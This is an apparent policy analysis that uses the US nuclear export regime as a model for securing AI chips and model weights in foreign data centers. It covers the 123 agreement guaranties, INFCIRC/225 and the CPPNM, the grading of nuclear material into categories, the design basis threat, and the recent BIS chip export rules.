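# Physical Protection of Exported Nuclear Material as a Model for Securing AI Data Centers Abroad

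## What nuclear physical protection is and what an AI data center holds

In the nuclear field, physical protection means measures to prevent, detect and respond to theft of nuclear material or sabotage of a nuclear facility. In practice, these are fences, locks, alarms, background checks on staff, and a response force close enough to arrive before a thief escapes. A country with a reactor has its own reasons to pay for these measures. If the reactor or its fuel came from the United States, the country has usually also promised the US government that it will provide them, because American law makes that promise a condition of nuclear cooperation.

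Advanced computer chips now raise a comparable problem. American companies design most of the processors that train and run the leading AI models, and many of these processors are in data centers abroad, sometimes alongside copies of the models. This makes the United States a supplier state, in roughly the position of a seller of reactor fuel. Its exports are dangerous in the wrong hands, and they are kept in buildings it does not control, in host states with their own police and priorities. Whether the nuclear promise would work for chips depends on what needs protection and from whom.

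### Guarding, inspecting and licensing

People often confuse physical protection, safeguards and export licensing. They address different adversaries, and a clause that works well for one may do nothing for the others.

Physical protection is meant to stop theft and sabotage, whether by outsiders or by people who work at the plant. The host state guards the plant or requires its operator to do so. Both the supplier and the host want the material to stay where it is.

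Safeguards are meant to detect cheating by the host state itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes them as the activities by which it can verify that a state is keeping its commitments not to use nuclear programs for weapons. It applies them under agreements with more than 140 states, and its inspectors check each state's accounts of its nuclear material against what is actually there. A plant can do well on safeguards and badly on physical protection, or the reverse. A government with a spotless inspection record may keep its fuel in a storeroom that a skilled thief could open, while a government that secretly wants a bomb will guard its plutonium with great care.

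The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. According to an article in the Acronym Institute's journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, the United States government uses "safeguards" imprecisely, often paired with "security", for everything from physical protection to the accounting of material. Anyone who borrows language from American documents has to check which sense the drafter meant. International terms have changed too. The IAEA's draft glossary (2020) traces the agency's guidance back to the physical protection of nuclear material, which it developed through the 1980s and 1990s in successive versions of INFCIRC/225. Since 2002 the agency has used the broader term "nuclear security", which also covers material accounting and, importantly for data centers, computer security.

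Export licensing is the supplier's decision whether to ship at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of nuclear material, and its criteria include both IAEA safeguards and adequate physical security in the receiving state. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 advanced AI chips needed a license for about 40 countries, and anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The terms can change quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

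Of the three, only licensing has a mature counterpart for AI. But a chip license, whatever conditions BIS attaches, binds companies and places no duty on the government of the country where the chips end up. That government controls the police, the courts and the border.

### The 123 agreement

The nuclear system fills that gap with a contract between governments, called a 123 agreement. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires one before the United States exports reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, explains that an agreement authorizes cooperation but does not guarantee it, and that each export still needs its own license or other authorization. An agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons must meet nine criteria unless the President grants an exemption. The partner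 accepts permanent safeguards on what it receives, agrees not to use it for explosives or any military purpose, and needs American consent to pass it on. It also guarantees the material's physical security. The State Department negotiates the text, with technical help and concurrence from the Department of Energy, and Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review it. An agreement without exemptions can take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements in force, which cover 50 countries, the IAEA and the authorities on Taiwan.

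A country that supplies nuclear material to another still has reason to care how the host country guards it, because a bomb made from stolen plutonium can go off anywhere, including in the country that supplied the plutonium. The host pays for the guards, but much of the harm from a theft might fall elsewhere, so a host that considers only its own risks may reasonably spend less than its supplier would like.

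American law treats this as a defense matter. Under Section 133 of the same act, as Kerr and Nikitin describe it, the Secretary of Energy must consult the Secretary of Defense before approving certain transfers of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 5 kilograms of uranium enriched above 20 percent. They consult on whether the protection will be adequate to deter theft, sabotage and terrorism. A Secretary of Defense who sees a genuine terrorist threat must set out the risk in writing and describe the upgrades needed. Section 133 covers protection during transport. The material may then stay in the host country for decades, and the physical security guarantee in the 123 agreement has to cover that period.

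A guarantee of "security" means little without a standard behind it, and that standard is often INFCIRC/225. The document is advisory, but some bilateral agreements require it for the material supplied under them. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*, an Australian government paper, notes that this gives it legal force. The agreement then creates the obligation, while the technical detail can stay in a document that specialists revise. This separation is probably the most attractive feature of the nuclear model for anyone drafting something similar for AI.

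### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center looks from the outside like a large warehouse with an unusually heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. It contains rows of racks, which are metal cabinets about as tall as a person. Each rack holds servers, and the servers hold accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models by doing enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A single accelerator is small enough to carry in one hand and can cost as much as a car. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, including the H100, the H200 and the newer GB300.

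Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, connected by a fast internal network so that they can work on one problem at once. Other connections lead out of the building. Customers use them to send requests, and engineers use them to manage the machines, often from another country. Because of these connections, the fence does not clearly mark where a site ends. American rules now count "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose network connections let them operate as a single pooled resource.

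BIS measures a site's computing power in "total processing performance", or TPP, which combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision at which it works. Its November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that many chips fill fewer than a hundred servers, or part of one hall. A draft American rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 reserved its heaviest requirements for much larger clusters, those with 200,000 or more GB300 chips.

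Besides chips, an AI data center holds model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls them "the numerical parameters that encode an AI model's intelligence". A site that trains a model produces weights and saves copies of them as it goes. A site that only runs a model for users also needs a copy, because the chips have to load the weights into memory to run the model. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model elsewhere without its developer's permission. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If an operator runs only models whose developers have published the weights, it needs to guard the chips but not the weights.

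Data center ownership fits poorly with the model of a host state and its power plant. In an invented but ordinary case, a local property company owns the building, and a cloud company operates it with chips leased from an investment fund. An American AI developer keeps its weights there, and a bank in a third country rents the capacity to run them. The host government owns none of it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) addresses its advice to those who "own, operate, finance or supply hardware to data centers", and these may all be different companies. The most distant party is the customer who rents computing power and never touches the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses the usual name for this arrangement, "remote access", and notes that the new American rule regulates it without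 defining it.

A host state's promise could bind all of these companies only if the state imposed matching duties on them in its own law.

### Four things a supplier may fear

Once the chips and weights are abroad, the supplier state has four main things to worry about:

1. Someone removes the chips and uses or sells them elsewhere.
2. Someone copies the weights.
3. Someone damages the site or seizes it.
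4. Someone whom the supplier never approved uses the computing power, with the chips still in their racks.

Removal of the chips is the closest match to the theft of nuclear material, and physical protection addresses it directly. Gates, inventories and exit searches protect servers from thieves much as they protect nuclear fuel. They are unlikely to stop the company that owns the chips from shipping them to a forbidden buyer, because the guards work for the company and would probably help. American officials call this diversion, and concern about it led them to extend chip licensing in November 2026 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Legal 500 describes as countries suspected of diversion.

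Physical protection addresses only some of the threats to model weights. It can stop an intruder with a portable drive and make theft harder for a bribed technician, but it does not stop an attacker who comes in over the network. That requires computer security, which the older idea of physical protection did not include, although the IAEA's wider notion of nuclear security now does. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, tried to cover both physical and computer security. As Jenner & Block describe it, companies could store the most capable models' weights abroad only if they had their headquarters in the most trusted group of countries and used data centers that met strict cybersecurity and physical standards. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

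Nuclear physical protection has addressed sabotage of the site from the start. A response force is the right defense against seizure by an armed gang, but it cannot stop the host government from seizing the site, because the force belongs to that government. To deal with a host that breaks its commitments, nuclear agreements rely on other clauses, such as safeguards and the American right to demand the material back if the partner tests a nuclear device.

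Physical protection does not cover unapproved use, because nobody breaks in and nothing leaves the building. The customer has a paid account but may be training a model for a company that could not lawfully have bought the chips. The closest nuclear equivalent is safeguards, which check what a legitimate holder does with its nuclear material. The BIS rule of November 2026 addresses unapproved use by requiring a license when a supplier knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the use of their computing power changes.

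The nuclear model therefore helps most against theft and sabotage, less against the copying of weights, and hardly at all against customers who should not have access or a host country that stops honoring its commitments. Recent American policy has shifted toward controlling customers, where the nuclear model helps little. According to Holland & Knight, the rule that tightened control over who uses the computing power also removed the control on exported weights and the Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) status, which would have let approved operators receive chips without individual licenses.

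### The question for a drafter

American officials have required or proposed assurances from host governments at least twice. The Data Center VEU status, which BIS created in October 2024, required the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The draft export rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 went further. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, it envisaged direct negotiations and security assurances between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more GB300 chips held by one organization in one country, and buyers of medium-sized installations would have had to allow American authorities to inspect them on site.

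"Safe and secure" fairly summarizes what a supplier wants, but it is too vague to be a good obligation. It doesn't specify a threat, so a host could post two guards at the door and claim to have complied. A usable article would have to identify the chips and model weights it covers, the attacker the site must withstand, the companies the host must bring under its own law, who may enter to check, and what happens if the site falls short.

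Partners in nuclear cooperation must guarantee the physical protection of American nuclear material. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit for Congress, found that American agencies had limited ability to monitor or evaluate that protection. In later testimony, GAO repeated that the agreements contained no specific rights of access for this purpose and that the responsible agencies were not systematically reviewing their partners' security. These gaps existed even though the dangers of nuclear material are widely recognized. They raise the questions of what a security article in an AI agreement would have to contain and whether it would work.

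## How a nuclear supplier binds its partner to protect the material

American law requires a partner country to promise to guard American nuclear material. In 1978 Congress rewrote Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act to list the terms an agreement for nuclear cooperation must contain. American negotiators have to obtain those terms from the partner, and the NRC has to consider physical security again before it licenses a shipment. The statute does not specify wall thickness or the number of guards. That detail comes from the IAEA's guidance in INFCIRC/225.

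### The guaranty in Section 123

Paragraph (6) of Section 123(a), as worded in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*, requires an agreement to include "a guaranty by the cooperating party that adequate physical security will be maintained". The guaranty covers nuclear material transferred under the agreement and any special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) that the partner uses in an American reactor or produces with one. A country that buys an American reactor but gets its fuel elsewhere must still guarantee the United States adequate security for that fuel and for the plutonium that forms in it.

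The U.S. Congress did not define "adequate" here, but Section 4 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 defines a closely related term, "physical security measures," as measures to reasonably ensure that nuclear material goes only to authorized uses and to prevent theft and sabotage. Ensuring authorized use goes beyond guarding in the ordinary sense. In practice, this is mainly the role of safeguards, and the later steps deal almost entirely with theft and sabotage.

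The security guaranty in paragraph (6) covers only material, while the safeguards guaranty in paragraph (1) covers "nuclear materials and equipment". An AI agreement that copied paragraph (6) would have a serious gap, because chips are equipment. The guaranty in paragraph (1) also lasts as long as the material stays under the partner's control, even if the agreement ends. Paragraph (6) has no such language, so agreements usually add a clause that keeps the security article in force after termination. Paragraph (4) lets the United States demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, but not if the partner fails to guard the material. A negotiator who wants the same remedy for bad security has to write it into the agreement.

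Still, one strength of the guaranty is that it binds the American side too. The recent agreement with Saudi Arabia shows why this matters. It omits the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access and which American governments of both parties had long pressed partners to accept. The Atomic Energy Act does not require the protocol (Arms Control Association, 2026). The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 made it harder to leave out, but the administration met that act's terms by sending Congress a report in November 2025 that justified the omission. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the restriction no longer applies 90 days after such a report.

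Leaving out the security guaranty would be much harder. The President would have to determine that including it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution in favor of the agreement, whereas an ordinary agreement takes effect if Congress does nothing. I expect few administrations would make that much political effort to spare a partner the cost of guards.

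### From "adequate" to a numbered document

Section 127 of the same act makes the same requirement a condition of each export. The third criterion in the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports* is that "adequate physical security measures will be maintained" for the exported items. This version covers "material or facilities", so it applies to a reactor as well as its fuel. Once the NRC has issued regulations on the subject, measures count as adequate if they give protection equivalent to what those regulations require.

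A companion provision gave the NRC 60 days from March 10, 1978 to write the physical protection levels, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Energy and Defense. The levels had to be "no less strict" than any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes, so the NRC may ask for more than the guidelines do. It also has to judge for itself whether the levels are adequate, and it may consider that risks differ from place to place.

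The resulting rule is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Section 110.42 restates the export criterion and defines adequate protection as protection equivalent to that in Section 110.44. Section 110.44 requires protection at least comparable to the recommendations in INFCIRC/225. It now cites Revision 5, which the IAEA published in January 2011, but until 2014 it cited Revision 4, from 1999. The update lagged because a federal regulation can incorporate only a fixed edition of an outside document, so the NRC has to amend its rule before a new revision applies.

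Under Section 110.44, the NRC judges physical protection for a whole country rather than for a single plant. It relies on written assurances from the recipient government and on what American officials learn through visits, exchanges of information and other sources. The finding remains open to review. Judging the whole country means the NRC need not start again with every shipment, but it can miss a badly run site.

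The export criterion has exceptions. Kerr and Nikitin note that the NRC may license some nuclear equipment under Section 109 of the act on fewer conditions. The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on the items, not use them for explosives, and not transfer them without American consent, but the conditions do not include physical security. The President can also authorize an export that the NRC has found does not meet the criteria, by issuing an executive order that goes before Congress for 60 days of continuous session.

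A license condition works best when the buyer expects to buy again. The operator of an American-supplied reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and each new license gives the supplier a chance to ask about security. A data center needs no such resupply. Its owner may want the next generation of chips, but the installed chips will keep working even if the supplier finds the security inadequate.

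### How advice becomes an obligation

INFCIRC/225 is advisory, so it is worded mostly with "should". An agreement can make its recommendations binding with one sentence, in which each party undertakes that it *shall* apply protection at least equivalent to them. A state that falls below the recommended level then breaches its agreement with its partner.

The technique has limits. "At least equivalent" lets a host use different measures if the result is as good, which is sensible, but the two sides may disagree about whether it is. Some of the recommendations also leave decisions to the state. INFCIRC/225 recommends, for instance, that the state define the threat its facilities must withstand. A host that assumes a weak attacker may build weak defenses and still follow the document, at least formally.

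The wording of the article determines what happens when the IAEA revises the guidance. The table compares two American agreements with clauses from other nuclear cooperation texts.

| Text | Revision of INFCIRC/225 | Later revisions | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE agreement (2009) | Revision 4 | Bind once both parties accept them | Review from time to time, and whenever either party thinks new measures may be necessary |
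| US–South Korea agreement (2015) | Revision 5 | Bind once both parties accept them | Consultation between the parties, with a standing commission that has a working group on nuclear security |
| Sample clauses on Law Insider | Revision 4; some add Revision 5 | Bind once "accepted by the Parties" | None in the clause |
| IAEA technical assistance agreement | Revision 1 | Apply automatically | None in the clause |

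Law Insider, a website that collects contract language, reproduces the sample clauses without naming the parties. The clauses require protection "at a level not lower than" the one in the IAEA document. They cover equipment as well as material, unlike paragraph (6) of the American statute, so nuclear practice does not prevent a drafter from extending the promise to hardware.

Under the technical assistance agreement, unlike the other texts, new revisions of the recommendations apply without further consent. But a government that receives help through the IAEA promises only that it "shall be guided by" the recommendations "as they may be revised from time to time". Under the other texts, the parties make a stronger promise, to meet a stated level of protection, but that level is tied to an edition they have already seen. Governments seem to make this trade knowingly, since few would accept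 a firm duty to meet a standard that other people have yet to write.

The treaty itself can also set the levels, as the 1988 agreement between the United States and Japan does by listing minimum levels of protection in an annex. This avoids any question about which edition applies, but the treaty levels cannot change until both governments agree.

An agreement that fixes the edition of the IAEA's recommendations can soon be out of date. The United States and the UAE signed their agreement in May 2009, and the IAEA published Revision 5 less than two years later. Revision 5 added a recommendation to protect the computer systems used for physical protection, safety and material accounting against cyber attack. Unless both governments accept the new revision, the treaty duty stays at the 1999 level while the NRC applies the 2011 level to new exports. The supplier could then refuse the next shipment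 for a weakness that does not breach the agreement, but it would have a weaker claim over the material already delivered. The nuclear articles leave it to the parties to raise a new revision. For AI, where methods of attack change faster, a drafter would probably want a date by which the parties must consider each one.

### The Saudi agreement

The agreement with Saudi Arabia is the newest case. According to the Arms Control Association, the American energy secretary signed it on July 20, 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed it on July 22. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3 by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. AGSI says the review by Congress began with the agreement's submission on July 24. The Arms Control Association, which worked from the transmitted documents, gives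 August 24 and adds that the Congressional Record noted them on August 27. The later date seems more reliable. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several countries recognized Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

The administration did not exempt the agreement from any of the Section 123 criteria, so the guaranty of adequate physical security applies in full. It will have to hold for decades, since AGSI describes a 30-year deal. Saudi Arabia is making this promise before it has much to guard. The Arms Control Association reports that the country's research reactor is complete but has no fuel, and that it is still seeking a builder for its first two power reactors. The official American assessment of the agreement says Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and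 dual-use regulations". Those rules are distinct from physical protection, but the gap is a reminder that a government can sign a promise years before it has the laws and officials to carry it out.

The harder problem is how to protect an enrichment plant that has not yet been built. After a two-year joint study, the agreement could lead to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia with American technology. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run, with centrifuges that Saudi staff could not examine. The Arms Control Association asks how the United States would secure such a plant and its technology during a war, and what it would do if Saudi Arabia tried to seize or nationalize the site after a break in relations.

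Such a plant is the closest nuclear parallel to an American-run data center in the Gulf, because Americans would operate valuable American equipment on land where another government commands the police. Paragraph (6) would cover the uranium in the plant but not the centrifuges. Section 127 covers facilities, but as a condition the NRC considers before export. Protecting the technology after delivery, including from the host, would depend on terms the two governments negotiate separately. The administration has told Congress of two confidential side letters on implementation, and the Arms Control Association thinks they probably contain more detail on enrichment.

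### The convention on physical protection

Unlike a bilateral article, which binds two governments, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) binds all its parties. It opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. The American agreements with the UAE and South Korea refer to both the CPPNM and INFCIRC/225.

The convention's original text mainly covered nuclear material in international transport. Article 3 requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure "as far as practicable" that such material is protected at the levels set in an annex. This duty applies to material on the party's territory, and on its ships and aircraft when they carry the material to or from that state. Article 4 bars a party from exporting nuclear material, or authorizing its export, without assurances that it will be protected at those levels during the journey. The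 levels depend on the category of material. For the most dangerous category, they include escorts who watch the shipment constantly and stay in close contact with a response force.

The 1980 text did impose some domestic duties. Parties had to make theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. But it did not require them to guard reactors or domestic storerooms to any particular level. This was a large omission, because nuclear material spends far more time in buildings than on ships.

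The parties adopted an amendment in 2005 to fill this gap, and it took effect in May 2016, once enough of them had ratified it. Under the new Article 2A, each state must establish, implement and maintain "an appropriate physical protection regime" for the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime must protect material in use, storage and transport against theft, and protect both material and facilities against sabotage. It must also provide for a rapid search for missing material and limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. The state must have laws governing physical protection and a competent authority to apply them. A state that joined the original convention but has not ratified the amendment is bound only by the original duties.

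Article 2A also lists twelve Fundamental Principles. Several assign responsibility to the state (including during international transport), to a competent authority with enough independence and resources, and to the license holder that runs the plant. Another calls for a framework of laws and regulations. Under the rest, the state should base protection on a current evaluation of the threat, grade it by the consequences of an attack, and use several layers so that one failure does not give an attacker access to the material. It should also plan for emergencies, check the quality of its measures, encourage a security culture among staff, and keep sensitive details confidential.

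Parties must apply these twelve principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Critics can fairly call that an escape clause, since a poor state may claim that a measure was not practicable for it. But the phrase does not qualify the basic duty to have a regime backed by laws and an authority, so a state with no regulator at all would have trouble invoking it.

The amended convention's lack of required protection levels for material inside a country seems a bigger weakness. The annex that prescribes surveillance and escorts still deals with international transport, including storage along the way. For an ordinary storeroom or reactor, the convention offers principles but no table of required measures. The bilateral agreement adds most here, because its reference to INFCIRC/225 attaches a recommended level of protection to material that stays in the country. The convention's duty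 applies wherever the material came from, which the agreement cannot match. According to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, Saudi Arabia acceded to the CPPNM in January 2009, more than 17 years before it signed the agreement with the United States.

### Why other suppliers ask for the same thing

A buyer who dislikes American terms can turn to other suppliers. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. If one supplier demanded expensive security and the others did not, it would lose sales, and the material might be no better protected.

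The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists partly to prevent this. Its 48 member states, including the United States, Russia and China, follow common guidelines for nuclear exports. The guidelines call for effective physical protection of the nuclear materials and facilities on the group's control list, at levels the suppliers have agreed among themselves. The recipient government is responsible for implementing these measures, but the guidelines also say that supplier and recipient should agree on the levels, and that the parties to a shipment should settle in advance who is responsible for it in transit. A Russian or French seller should therefore ask for much the same promise as an American one.

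The guidelines are not legally binding, so how well they hold depends on whether the group's members see an advantage in following them. In 2011 the group made the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition for supplying enrichment technology. The Saudi agreement opens a path to such a transfer without the protocol, and the Arms Control Association warns that other suppliers may follow the precedent. Physical protection has so far been less contentious, perhaps because hosts have little to gain from the theft of their own material. The same would partly hold for chips, since data center owners also want to prevent theft. But a chip supplier would still have to consider whether rival sellers would demand the same protection, and no comparable group currently sets the requirements.

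### How much the host has promised

All these instruments leave the guarding to the host. Under the amended CPPNM, responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". This makes sense because only the host can arm a response force on its own soil, run background checks in its own police records, or send a thief to prison. No government would hand such powers to its fuel supplier, and dividing responsibility might leave each side waiting for the other to act.

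The drawback is that the supplier has a promise about a result but little say in how the host achieves it. Under the convention, a state need not provide information that its own law forbids it to share, or that would endanger the physical protection of the material. That is reasonable too, since details of the alarms could help a thief. But the host often has the strongest grounds for withholding the facts the supplier would need to judge the protection.

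"Adequate" has a fairly firm meaning when the NRC considers an export, because the regulation ties it to Revision 5. Its meaning is less firm between the two governments. The agreement sets a minimum level of protection, but the host chooses the measures and usually judges the threat, and the consultation clause does not specify whose view prevails if the supplier finds the result too weak. Suppose an American team thinks a response force 40 minutes away is too far, and the host replies that its locks would delay an intruder for an hour. Both positions fit the terms of the article, and the governments can consult indefinitely while the material stays where it is.

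The nuclear texts set a general duty to provide "adequate" protection and leave a separate document to define what that means. A stricter word would not necessarily help, because a promise of "maximum" security would be impossible to keep. A detailed list of measures would go out of date or fit one plant and not the next. The approach works only if the separate document specifies how much protection each kind of material needs, which INFCIRC/225 does by sorting the material into categories.

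## How nuclear material is graded and what each grade requires

A thief who wants a bomb would rather steal a few kilograms of plutonium than a truckload of ordinary reactor fuel, so the IAEA recommends a "graded approach", in which protection gets stronger as the possible harm from theft or sabotage gets worse. For theft, the grade depends on how useful the material is for a weapon, how much of it there is, and how hard it would be to carry away.

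INFCIRC/225 combines these considerations in one table. The thresholds below come from Revision 5, which the agency published as *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The CPPNM has the same thresholds in an annex.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
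| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 5 kg or more | Less than 5 kg, more than 1 kg | 1 kg or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to 10% or more but below 20%, unirradiated | None | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg, more than 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10%, unirradiated | None | None | 10 kg or more |
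| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium, or low-enriched fuel (below 10% fissile content) | None | Any amount | None |

For enriched uranium, the weights refer only to the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share above the 0.7 percent found in nature. For amounts too small for Category III, the IAEA recommends only "prudent management practice".

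The line at 20 percent enrichment is where GAO starts counting uranium as weapons-usable. GAO notes that most commercial reactor fuel is only 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so a thief would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from it. The Category I thresholds are well below the amount needed for a bomb. For safeguards, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which someone might make a first weapon. The lower physical protection thresholds leave a margin, which makes sense because a thief could combine material from several thefts.

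Irradiated fuel has its own row because its radiation makes it hard to handle. A state may lower fuel that started in Category I or II by one category if its dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour, measured one meter from the unshielded fuel. A person standing there for about five hours would absorb a dose that is often fatal. Ordinary power reactor fuel moves to a stricter category, from Category III when fresh to Category II when spent, by which time it contains plutonium. States may choose a different category for irradiated fuel on their own territory.

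Specialists call the deterrent effect of radiation "self-protection", and it has become harder to rely on. In its plan for revising the recommendations, the IAEA (2024) says that concerns about self-protection grew in the early 2000s as the terrorist threat changed. A thief who expects to die may complete the theft before the radiation stops him. The radiation also fades with time, so an old research reactor fuel element stored in a pool can drop below the radiation level that qualifies it for a lower category and return to its original one.

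### Grading four inventories

A laboratory with 5.2 kilograms of fresh uranium metal enriched to 93 percent has 4.84 kilograms of uranium-235. This is below the Category I threshold of 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so the metal is in Category II. If the laboratory buys another 200 grams of the same metal, its uranium-235 rises to 5.02 kilograms and the whole stock moves into Category I.

A second laboratory holds 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1.2 kilograms of plutonium. Each alone falls in Category II. For American sites, the NRC adds such materials together and counts each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, because the plutonium threshold is lower by the same factor. The total is 2.5 + (2.5 × 1.2) = 5.5 kilograms, above the 5-kilogram threshold, so the combined stock needs the strictest protection.

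The table alone is not enough to grade 3 kilograms of plutonium divided equally between two buildings. The IAEA's guide to applying Revision 5, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, has an appendix on adding up material. A sensible test is whether one raid could reach both buildings. If they share a fence and a guard force, it probably could, and the site should count as Category I. If they are 200 kilometers apart and each has its own guards, they can fairly be treated as two Category II stores. Without such a rule, an operator could avoid the cost of Category I protection by moving half the plutonium to another building on the same site.

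Finally, a power plant receives 25 tonnes of fresh fuel enriched to 4 percent. The shipment contains a tonne of uranium-235, 200 times the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium, but it stays in Category III. Each fuel assembly for a common type of reactor weighs more than half a tonne, so a thief would need a crane and a truck to take the fuel, and then an enrichment plant to enrich it further for a weapon.

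### Measures for each category

The IAEA recommends protecting nuclear material in nested areas. Category III material belongs in a limited access area, which people may enter only with permission. Category II material belongs in a protected area inside it, and Category I material in an inner area inside that. The table below summarizes the main recommendations. Category II includes the measures for Category III, and Category I includes the measures for both.

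| Measure | Category III | Category II adds | Category I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Limited access area | Protected area with a physical barrier and intrusion alarms | Inner area, with a strong room for unattended material |
| Access control | Authorized people only | Few entrances; identity checks; escorts for people without clearance | Fewest possible people; a record of everyone who enters |
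| Searches | No routine search specified | People, packages and vehicles at the entrance and exit | Further searches at the inner area; no private vehicles inside it |
| Guards and response | Enough to deal with an intrusion | Guards at all hours, random patrols, a permanently staffed alarm station | Exercises at least once a year, such as mock attacks |
| Insider measures | Protection of keys and access lists from tampering | Checks on the trustworthiness of staff | Constant surveillance of anyone in the inner area, for example by working in pairs |
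| Transport | Advance notice to the receiver; locks and seals where practicable | Security plan approved beforehand; search of the vehicle | Guards with the shipment; a control center that tracks it |

Costs probably rise most from Category III to Category II, because staffing a single guard post day and night takes about five employees. This gives site managers a strong reason to keep stocks small or give up highly enriched uranium altogether, which may be one of the system's more useful effects.

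A host may substitute equivalent measures, such as cameras for some of the patrols. Revision 5 does not specify how thick the strong room's walls must be or how quickly the guards must arrive, because both depend on who is expected to attack.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat describes the attacker that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. It typically covers the number of attackers, their weapons, tools and vehicles, their training, and whether they have help from an insider. The state writes it, usually through its nuclear regulator with advice from the intelligence services, police and military. Operators then design their protection against it. The IAEA recommends a design basis threat for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For lesser targets, a state may use a simpler threat assessment.

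The NRC publishes an outline of the American version. It describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have inside help. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The NRC keeps the numbers and the detailed capabilities secret because a group that knew how many attackers a plant had prepared for would bring more.

With this description, a regulator can test whether a site's security is "adequate". If the state has specified, for example, six attackers with rifles, power tools and an accomplice on the staff, the regulator can ask the operator to show by calculation that the site's security would defeat them, then send a team of six to stage a mock attack. The NRC runs such exercises at American nuclear power plants at least once every three years.

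A design basis threat also limits the operator's responsibility, because the state has to deal with anything stronger. American reactor operators, for instance, do not have to design their plants to withstand an attack by a foreign government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, considers the traditional focus on terrorists too narrow. Its *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) cites armed attacks on nuclear power plants and argues that nuclear security must now account for threats from states, even though the IAEA does not usually deal with these. Any such change would place new duties mainly on governments, because no private guard force could defeat an army.

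### The timing test

Barriers seldom stop a determined attacker permanently. They take time to break, and protection succeeds if the delay remaining after detection exceeds the response time:

*delay remaining after the alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for the response force to arrive*

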